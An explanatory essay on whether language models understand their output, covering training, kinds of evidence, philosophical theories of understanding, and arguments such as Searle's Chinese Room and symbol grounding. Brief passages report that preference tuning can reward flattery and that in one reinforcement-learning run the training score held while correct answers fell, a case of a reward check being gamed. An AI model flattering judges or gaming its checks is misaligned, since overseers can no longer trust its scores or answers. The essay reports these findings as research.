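# Whether AI systems understand what they produce, and how people can learn from it

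## How language models produce text, and the two questions about understanding

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers all ask whether artificial intelligence systems understand the text they produce. The question mostly concerns large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write explanations, proofs, code and advice. A related question is what people can learn from such text if the system that wrote it may not understand the subject. Part of the disagreement is over what it means to understand something. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, who tests AI models at Harvard, says the field has no consensus on this.

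### How developers make a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The best pet is a", it might give "dog" 40 per cent and "cat" 35 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of others.

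The probabilities come from arithmetic on the model's weights, adjustable numbers of which the largest models have more than a trillion. The weights start out random, and the first and longest stage of training, pre-training, gives them useful values. Developers collect trillions of tokens of human writing: web pages for the most part, with books, scientific papers and program code added. (In Dolma, a training collection that its makers published in full, web pages make up 85 per cent of three trillion tokens.) A training program then runs through the collection and compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that really comes next. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

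L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the weights. If the real text goes on with "dog", a model that gave "dog" 40 per cent adds log 0.4, about −0.92, to the sum. A model that gave it 80 per cent adds only −0.22. Over and over, the program shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction raises the total. Nobody tells the network what a pet is, or marks sentences as true or false.

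To produce text, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. During training, the model predicts each token from real text, but in use it works from text that includes its own earlier output, so a wrong word near the beginning becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a network's training goal reveals little about how the network meets it. We therefore can't conclude from the goal alone that the network holds only word statistics. A network can get the digits after "417 + 268 =" right because it has stored many sums, or because training has produced something in it that adds. Its score is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which is true without further investigation.

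Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may write four more questions, as on an exam paper. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes how developers turn this model into an assistant. They start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good answers written by experts and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. This teaches the model the form of an answer. The next stage is preference tuning, in which people, or a second model that predicts people's preferences, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Verma argues that this shapes taste well but correctness poorly, because flattery can sway these judges. An assistant's confident, helpful tone comes largely from these two stages, so it is a weak guide to whether the content is right.

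Where a program can check the result, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a sum with a known answer, or at code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so the method can reward solutions that appear in no human example. However, it depends on the check measuring the right thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Researchers also disagree about how much new ability this stage creates. Verma found that it mostly made existing ability more dependable. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. These experiments used fairly small models on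 one or a few processors, and the result may not apply to the leading laboratories' models.

### Written reasoning, tools and current systems

Developers now also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and gave a reason for every line, including that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The explanation for the wrong answer was as tidy as the one for the right answer. The steps a model writes also need not match the computation that produced its answer.

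Ordinary software, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, surrounds the model. It passes instructions to the model, carries out the web searches or calculations that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back in as text. This makes up for some limits of training. For example, Barolo notes that GPT-5, which the company OpenAI released in August 2025, had no training data from after September 2024, but a web search can supply more recent information. When the model and harness together repeat this loop until a task is finished, they form an agent.

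AI agents in December 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of 2023. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, ran more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and built a prototype operating system from an empty folder. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

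Language models also hallucinate, which means they fluently produce false statements and present them as fact. The standard example is a reference to an article that does not exist. Models produce false sentences through the same token-by-token process as true ones, so readers may not be able to tell from the style that a sentence is false.

### Believing, knowing and understanding

In everyday speech "understand" covers several conditions, and a person can meet some without the others. Suppose high tide at a harbour today is at three o'clock. A walker opens last year's tide table by mistake, and by coincidence it also gives three o'clock for this date. The walker's belief is true only by luck, so most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. An angler with this year's table does know the time. Neither needs to know why tomorrow's high tide will come about fifty minutes later. The harbour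 master can explain that the moon moves along its orbit while the earth turns, so the harbour needs the extra time to return to the same position beneath it. The harbour master can also work out that the delay would be longer if the moon orbited faster, which no tide table shows.

The same gap between knowing and understanding appears in schools. One pupil can recite that the area of a triangle is half the base times the height. Another understands why it is half, because two copies of the triangle make a parallelogram. When the teacher draws a trapezium, the second pupil cuts it into two triangles and finds the area without a new formula. Both pupils would get full marks on an exam that tested only the triangle formula.

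The harbour master and the classmate grasp how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Beckmann and Queloz start from much the same idea, which they find in Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections". Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of, and whether a machine could have it depends partly on the answer.

### What a good explanation shows

Teachers check whether a student understands a formula or is only reciting it by asking for an explanation, and this works well with people. The philosopher Cheryl Chen observes in the Harvard Gazette article that when someone says "It's raining", listeners assume the speaker knows about weather and has felt rain. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few good answers are enough to show that someone understands, because people misunderstand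 things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A correct definition therefore rules out nearly every misunderstanding that people actually have.

Language models do not necessarily make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Its explanation was clear and correct. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that do not rhyme, but when they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered no. A person who could explain the scheme that well would be unlikely to produce this mixture of answers.

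One older model's mistake is poor evidence about how well current systems can rhyme, but the problem with inferring that ability from a good definition applies more generally. Definitions of ABAB are common in textbooks and on web pages, so training on text could teach a model to define it well with or without teaching it to find a rhyme. A good definition alone therefore does not settle whether a model can rhyme, though it more or less would for a pupil.

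A model's failures can also mislead. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because, according to Barolo, they receive the word as tokens rather than as individual letters. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to models, holding that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has a capacity.

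### Understanding in a system and understanding with it

Arguments about AI and understanding often conflate how much understanding a system has with how much a person can gain by using it. Beckmann and Queloz separate these two questions, then follow the philosopher Emily Sullivan in linking them. On their view, how far people can understand things with a model depends notably on how much understanding the model has.

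The two questions are most closely linked in something like tutoring. A pupil who asks where the half in the formula for a triangle's area comes from, and then raises a doubt that no textbook covers, needs a source that can do more than reproduce stored sentences. Elsewhere the link is weaker. People learn every day from tide tables, which understand nothing, though people who understood tides worked out how to compile them. Readers also don't come to understand something just because the source understands it or is right. Independent programs have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Researchers are now trying to turn the proof into shorter explanations that specialists can follow.

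Whether people can learn from AI systems remains an open question whether or not the systems understand what they produce. Even if models understand nothing, their users still form beliefs from the output, and it matters whether those beliefs are true and whether the users could defend them. A student can also copy a correct answer from a model that understands a great deal and remember none of it. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even if the models don't know what disease is, and he considers that useful whether or not it counts as understanding. But a result can be useful without teaching people much, since a doctor who prescribes such a cure may know that it works but not why.

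### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument is relevant to both questions because we have to say what would count as understanding before we can test for it. Van Duijn and colleagues sort the empirical evidence on whether AI systems understand into three levels, and they show the difference with a test from child psychology. In the test, Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away, and the person being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it.

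Behavioural evidence is the answer a model gives. "The blue cupboard" is right, but the test is well known, and a model may reproduce the answer from published copies. Representational evidence comes from the network's internal activity. Researchers train a small classifier to use that activity to identify where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If this works, the information is probably present in the network, but the network may not use it, and a powerful enough classifier may have solved the puzzle by itself. Mechanistic evidence comes from intervening. Researchers change the network's internal representation of Maxi's belief from the blue cupboard to the green one and see whether the model's answer changes too. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence and the rarest, partly because it requires access to the weights, which limits most outside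 researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

Evidence about what people gain from AI systems has to come from studying people. Researchers can give an AI assistant to some learners and not others, then test everyone without AI to separate what learners retained from what the system supplied. They can also put errors or slanted advice into a system's answers and count how many readers notice. Random assignment lets such studies identify causes, but usually over a short period and on tasks the experimenter chose. Records of everyday use cover many more people pursuing their own purposes, but they show what users asked for and did next, and seldom what anyone learned. Cases where experts study a result that a machine found, as number theorists are now doing with the Riemann proof, can show what a person can learn from such a result with enough time and training, though few readers of an AI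 system's answers have either.

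## Theories of what understanding is

Most philosophers who write about understanding start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of people who understand why a cup of coffee spilled because they have linked the spill to the knee that knocked the table. Philosophers disagree about what the connections are and what it takes to "see" them, so a machine could meet one theory's conditions but not another's.

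### Knowing an explanation

On one view, understanding why something happens means having a correct explanation of it. *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (Khalifa, 2017) develops this view for empirical matters such as why the sky is blue. A correct explanation has to explain something that is at least approximately true, and the factor it cites has to make a difference to it. Blue light's short wavelength makes a difference, because if it were longer, the sky would be a different colour. Khalifa adds further conditions, some of which vary between disciplines. The scattering of light by air molecules, the mix of colours in sunlight and the workings of the eye also help to explain the colour. People better understand why the sky is blue the more completely they grasp all the correct explanations and the relations between them, which Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus.

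"Grasp" has to mean more than "know" here. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes physics students who must explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, and the block presses on the slope, which pushes back at right angles to its surface. Together, gravity and this push produce a force that points along the slope. Beginners struggle with the idea that a motionless slope pushes anything, and some learn by rote where to draw the arrow. These students believe the explanation, learned it from a competent teacher, and answer every exam question about slopes correctly. Strevens holds that they know the explanation but don't fully understand why the block slides. He thinks they lack the ability to recognise the property the explanation relies on. A student who grasped the slope's push would also recognise the same kind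 of push where a ladder leans against a wall.

### Grasping a whole subject

People also speak of understanding a subject, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War. The philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin give holistic accounts that suit this use. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, describes the idea these accounts share as a search for balance within one's whole system of thought. Contradictions and loose ends in that system reduce understanding, even if each belief has a good explanation on its own. For example, a student might be able to explain every battle of the Civil War without knowing how the battles fit together.

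Kvanvig also thinks that how beliefs fit together matters more for understanding than where they came from. In one of Kvanvig's examples, a reader with dyslexia reads an error-filled history of the Comanche and, by an enormous coincidence, misreads every error as a truth. The resulting beliefs are true by luck, so they aren't knowledge, but Kvanvig says the reader could still understand the subject if the beliefs are accurate and fit the reader's evidence. Duncan Pritchard and Stephen Grimm, among others, find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world by sheer luck. If Kvanvig is right, the strange way language models acquire their picture of a subject counts less against their understanding it than it may seem to.

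Khalifa argues that a theory of explanations already covers everything important about understanding a subject. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) disagrees and allows that a theory can provide understanding even if it only classifies things without explaining them. A good scheme for sorting plants into families might be an example.

### Being able to work things out

Other philosophers think understanding consists of being able to do certain things. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict what will happen if a part changes. Alison Hills calls the underlying skill cognitive control. Suppose a friend says that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. A listener can accept this on trust with only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Listeners who understand it can draw the conclusion from the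 reason themselves and make further inferences, for instance about a charity that gives money to people who aren't in need. According to Henk de Regt, scientists find a theory intelligible to the degree that they can use it.

James Woodward's version is the easiest to turn into a test. On this account, "seeing" connections means being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" The harbour master who could work out the tides for a faster moon would pass this test, but the angler with the tide table would not.

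Khalifa and Emily Sullivan reply that ordinary knowledge already includes this kind of ability to keep up with changes. A driver who knows that a traffic light is red, for example, would also have noticed if it had been green. This may well be right about traffic lights, but it is less convincing about Strevens's students, who reliably solve problems about slopes but might not be able to solve one about a ladder. Perhaps the disagreement is over how wide a range of cases someone has to handle. Strevens too doubts that there is a sharp line between knowledge accounts and ability accounts.

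### Compressing information

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. For example, just before an exam, a logic student may be able to recite more facts about logic than the teacher can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher hasn't memorised the derivation but can rebuild it from a few rules and methods, so on this account the teacher understands logic better.

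Wilkenfeld borrows a measure of size from statistics, called minimum description length. The total to minimise is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of a general rule and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data once one has the rule. Take a string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1. Writing it out takes a thousand digits, but "alternate, starting with 0" recovers all of it, so the second term is zero. If three digits break the pattern, the description must also give their positions, at a cost of about ten binary digits each. It is still far shorter than the string.

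This explains what is wrong with rote learning. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's memorised an entire proof for an exam, and forgetting even one trivial step would have left the student lost. An obvious objection is that a computer can shorten a proof by spotting repeated strings of symbols, which nobody would call understanding. Wilkenfeld answers that the theory concerns people, who could hardly store a proof that way, and that the kinds of compression people find useful generally bring understanding. This answer is reasonable for people but leaves a gap for machines, because the theory relies on the limits of human memory to rule out the wrong kinds of compression.

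### Whether understanding has to be true

The frictionless slope raises another problem, because no such slope exists. Without friction, a block on a slope of angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 30 degrees, that is 4.9 m/s². With friction, the acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), or about 4.05 m/s² at the same angle on a fairly slippery surface with a friction coefficient μ of 0.1. Physics teachers use the simple formula to help students understand sliding blocks, even though it gives the wrong acceleration for every real block.

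Elgin concludes that understanding does not always require truth. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, notes that Elgin goes further, claiming that people sometimes understand something precisely because an idealisation departs from the truth. Philosophers who disagree, known as factivists, reply that the false part isn't what helps. They can point to the truths a student learns from the frictionless slope, such as that a steeper slope makes the block speed up faster and that the block's mass makes no difference. Elgin's side can answer that students would have had trouble finding these truths if the example had included friction.

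Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in the definition of understanding until someone gives a good reason to remove it. *Explicating objectual understanding* treats fit with the facts as one factor in how good an understanding is. This second approach seems the most workable for AI systems. A system with a simplified internal picture can still qualify, depending on whether the simplifications distort the thing we want it to understand.

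### Degrees of understanding

An atmospheric physicist and a first-year student may both understand why the sky is blue, but the physicist understands it better. Khalifa uses cases like this to build a scale from minimal understanding, the least that counts as understanding, to ideal understanding, which nobody could improve on. In ordinary speech, "she understands why" is true if she comes close enough to the ideal for the purpose at hand. Khalifa knows that pressing the pedal makes the car go, which is enough understanding to drive it but far too little to repair it.

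*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) turns the scale into a formal logic. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands the orbit by classroom standards, but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. In Wei's notation, Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is the case. Someone at level 1 has an explanation. Level 2 represents everyday understanding, which on Wei's view also requires an explanation of why the first explanation works. To reach it, the child would need to see why the Sun's pull keeps the Earth in orbit instead of making it fall into the Sun. Ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every finite level. The logic doesn't specify what makes one standard higher than another, so two people with different standards in mind can agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about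 whether it understands.

### Asking the question of a machine

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose a framework for disputes about whether a system understands something, without endorsing any one theory of understanding. They start from the question "Does S understand T?" and ask people to specify both the system, S, and what it is supposed to understand, T. A system might understand English grammar but not the meanings of English words. Understanding a programming language may also differ in kind from understanding a person.

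S can refer to a system at four levels:

- A base system is a general type, such as language models as a class.
- A trained system is one particular model with fixed weights, such as GPT-3.5.
- An embedded system is a trained model together with resources it can draw on, such as web search or a person's step-by-step prompts.
- A distributed system is a whole group, for example a model and the person who prompts it, and the group may understand something that no single member does.

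Whether a proof is understood may depend on whether we are asking about the AI alone or a larger system that includes it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The answer could differ for Claude alone, Claude with a proof checker, and Claude and Alpöge as a pair.

Chen and colleagues then sort theories of understanding into two core accounts. On model-based accounts, understanding consists of something inside the system, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the subject. On ability-based accounts, it consists of what the system can do. Some theories combine the two. Chen and colleagues give the example of Wilkenfeld's theory, which requires both a compact representation and the ability to use it. Either core account can also require conscious experience or the right causal history, meaning that the subject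 itself helped to shape the system's model or abilities.

### A table against a formula

To compare the accounts, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances, and EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t². On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent.

The formula can be less accurate than the table of measurements because it leaves out air resistance, while the measurements include its effect. For example, a ball that air resistance limits to a top speed of 30 metres per second falls about 38 metres in three seconds, but the formula gives 44.1.

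A model-based account favours EQUATION despite its lower score, because EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, including that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP represents this relationship at best implicitly, in its list of entries. But a system can contain a representation without using it. We might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they keep misapplying it, even if a scan showed that their brain encodes the law. Supporters of model-based accounts also have to say which internal properties matter and find reliable ways to detect them.

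The verdict of an ability-based account depends on which abilities count. If only the test score matters, LOOK-UP wins. If the program must also handle new cases, we can try 2.5 seconds, assuming the table has entries only for whole seconds. EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP returns nothing. A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to average the entries on either side. Using values that ignore air resistance, 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, it would then return 31.9 metres, which is close, but it would still fail for times beyond the last entry. The programs also differ on Woodward's question. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the same object would fall about 5 metres in 2.5 seconds. EQUATION can give that answer if its user can change g, but LOOK-UP cannot because its table covers only falls on Earth.

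So an ability theorist can prefer EQUATION without looking inside it. It is harder to decide how much understanding to credit it with. EQUATION's success with compact objects in a vacuum doesn't show that it understands falling objects in general, and it would do badly with a feather falling through air.

If understanding requires a certain causal history, the two programs are harder to compare. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table has a direct link to real falling objects. That might support a claim that it understands something narrow about them, though saying it understands gravity would be too generous. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from, but Chen and colleagues think its success is good evidence that real measurements shaped it somehow. People may disagree about the two programs because they have assumed different histories for them. Requiring conscious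 experience doesn't help to separate the programs, since nothing suggests that either has any.

### What a score is evidence of

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dispute with two fictional scientists. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply, and Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does. They agree about both programs and their scores, so further test results may not settle the disagreement. Dr Benchmark thinks performing well is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks understanding is something separate that performance is a sign of, as a fever is a sign of infection.

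A benchmark score can constitute understanding only on an ability-based account. On a model-based account, it is always indirect evidence about what is inside the system. Researchers who rely on benchmarks usually want to conclude that a system can reason in general, not just that it solved one set of problems, so they add unfamiliar ones. For an ability theorist, the right representation inside a system is evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself, because it gives a reason to expect success on cases nobody has tried.

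A test result that is good evidence about a person can be weaker evidence about a model. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score may not have reflected the general ability that the exam measures in people. GPT-4 might still have had that ability, but showing this would take separate evidence. Scores are even weaker evidence when developers train a system to do well on the test itself.

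### Whether understanding requires consciousness

One argument for the requirement appeals to imagination. People can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but feel that they understand the difference only when they see a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. If the improvement lies in the experience of picturing the two sizes, a system without experience can't have it. The argument is more persuasive when what must be understood is itself an experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well but lacks the experience. Similarly, it may be impossible to fully understand a grieving person without knowing what grief is like.

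Opponents point out that feelings are a poor guide to understanding. Carl Hempel warned that an explanation can satisfy people and still be scientifically worthless, and conspiracy theories give their believers a strong sense of understanding. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. De Regt concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

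These cases show that an "aha" moment doesn't make someone understand. They count less against the example of the bowling ball and the peppercorn, which is meant to show that picturing something helps, whatever understanding feels like. Chen and colleagues suggest an answer to that claim too. Perhaps people can build an accurate internal model of love only by falling in love, but they understand love because they have the model. A machine that got the same model some other way, if there is one, would then understand love too.

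If understanding requires experience, it is hard to tell whether an AI system understands, because there is no generally accepted measure of experience. The requirement has little appeal in the case of falling objects, because we can describe everything that EQUATION has and LOOK-UP lacks without mentioning experience. It matters more for a system that acts as a therapist, which might understand how to treat grief without fully understanding the person who is grieving.

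## Arguments over whether text-trained systems can understand

Several well-known arguments are meant to show that a computer can't understand language, however good its answers are. Philosophers made the first of them around 1980, decades before large language models existed. Some concern how a system produces its answers, and others what connects its words to the things they are about. None depends on the premise that understanding requires consciousness.

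### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could work out that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. Searle looks up their shapes in the rule book and passes out whichever symbols it prescribes. Unknown to Searle, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the outgoing ones are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs:

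1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. Searle doesn't understand any Chinese by doing this.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

A language model is also a program. Given enough paper and a very long time, anyone could do its arithmetic by hand without knowing what the numbers stood for. Searle considered a program that imitates the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He imagined a man doing the program's work by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. In Searle's view, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

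Defenders of AI reply that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that the person's head would now contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that only the English system connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese system connects squiggles with other squiggles. The only reason to think the Chinese system understands is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

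Searle is right that good answers don't settle whether the system understands. But the systems reply only has to show that we can't find out by asking the person, and memorising the rules doesn't obviously change that. Someone who memorised a chess program and carried out its instructions could beat strong players without understanding the reason for any move. Asking this person about the position would be a poor way to learn what the program can do. In Chen and colleagues' terms, Searle and the defenders are talking about different systems.

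Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle first points out that anyone who adds these causal links to the outside world concedes that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines the room inside the robot, where some of the incoming symbols come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones move the limbs. The person inside doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. Searle again infers that the whole system doesn't understand because the person inside doesn't, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject this answer too.

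Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines that do. He argues that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have, and that something made of other material might have them too. But he describes these powers only as biological, chemical and physical, which gives us no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

### A machine that looks up every answer

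In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagines a large team that lists every conversation people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

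Block imagines a machine that can reply sensibly to anything, but he holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the replies are produced.

One objection is that Block has just given "intelligence" a new meaning. Block answers with Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are really playing each other. Once we learn this, we stop calling Jones a genius, without changing what we mean by the word. This seems right, and it is why we can't tell from a transcript of good answers whether a language model understands.

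However, a language model can't be a table of the kind Block describes. Suppose the user makes 20 remarks in an hour and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. The table must cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰). A training collection of ten trillion (10¹³) tokens is far too small to contain them all. Millière and Buckner (2026) add in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that isn't in their training data.

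Models may generalise because their memory is limited. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, illustrates this with a line from Shakespeare, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____". A model that had memorised the sonnet could fill in "viewest" from memory. A model without room for every sonnet and physics textbook has to predict the word, and will do so better if it has learned something about how mirrors, faces and looking are related. Block's argument allows for this, because Block would count a machine's intelligence as its own if its builders had given it general ways to learn and solve problems.

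Showing that a model isn't a table doesn't show how much it understands. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptical position that models succeed at tasks close to their training examples and fail at tasks far from them. The patched table of falling distances from Chen and colleagues behaved similarly. Experiments are needed to determine whether this describes current models.

### Symbols without things

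Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner can't read. If meaning requires a link to something that isn't a symbol, then the symbols in such a program have no meaning of their own, and any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the people who read them. Harnad proposes tying the names of basic categories to sensory input and building other symbols from those names. Someone who can tell horses from other animals by sight could then learn "foal" from a definition.

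In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to language models. In their story, as retold by van Duijn and colleagues, two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes the place of one of the people. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear, because it has never encountered anything the words refer to. Bender and Koller hold that meaning connects the forms of words with things outside language. They argue that neither the octopus nor a model trained only on text can learn this connection, because both have access only to the forms. A year later Bender and other colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" because, on this view, they put word forms together by probability without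 reference to meaning.

The octopus's failure to help with the bear is weaker evidence than it looks, because the octopus may have failed only from having heard too little. It had overheard two people's chat, whereas a language model's training text includes many accounts of what people have done about bears, and current assistants can give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus meant nothing by its small talk either, even when it was successful. That claim has to rest on a theory of meaning, since nothing in the octopus's performance would show it.

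Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick which suggests that the learner with the dictionary may need less help than Harnad's comparison implies. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, a small grid drawn in text and a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters rotated the grid, but it failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough for it to work out the rest. The examples were also text, however, so a strict defender of Harnad's argument could say that GPT-3 had still only connected words to other words.

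### Meaning as a role in inference

Søgaard distinguishes two parts of meaning. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of language, such as the inference from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics concerns relations between language and the world, such as the one between the word "car" and actual cars. The dictionary and octopus arguments are about reference, so one way to answer them is to argue that reference matters less than they imply.

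Piantadosi and Hill made this argument in 2022. Their example, as Millière and Buckner explain, is "perpetual motion machine", a phrase that is meaningful although no such machine exists. People who understand the phrase know that the machine would run forever without fuel and that it is physically impossible. Such relations between concepts leave traces throughout human writing, so a model could learn them from text.

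The theory that a word's meaning is its place in a network of other words works well for "perpetual motion machine" and less well for "whiskey", which people can taste. Millière and Buckner raise further problems. If meaning depends on the whole network, revising one belief about whiskey could change the meaning of every other word. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned which sentences tend to come after others has learned which claims can be inferred from others. Block's well-known version of the theory requires the network to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

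### Reference through other people's words

Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can still talk about him. According to a theory that Saul Kripke developed, we can do this because we learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. This works even for speakers who know little about him or are badly mistaken. A pupil who thinks Napoleon was king of Spain still has a belief about Napoleon, though a false one.

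Mandelkern and Linzen use this theory to argue that language models can refer. The people who wrote the training text were part of the chain, so if a model counts as part of their language community, its "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon too. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) apply the same tradition to the octopus. Bender and Koller stress that the octopus couldn't pick out a word's referent from a set of objects, but people refer all the time to things they couldn't pick out.

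Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as their source used it, and a model may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner report several answers. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and says mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. A harder case is a model that draws a picture out of typed characters and makes up names for its parts. No earlier speaker used those names, so the model can't have inherited what they refer to.

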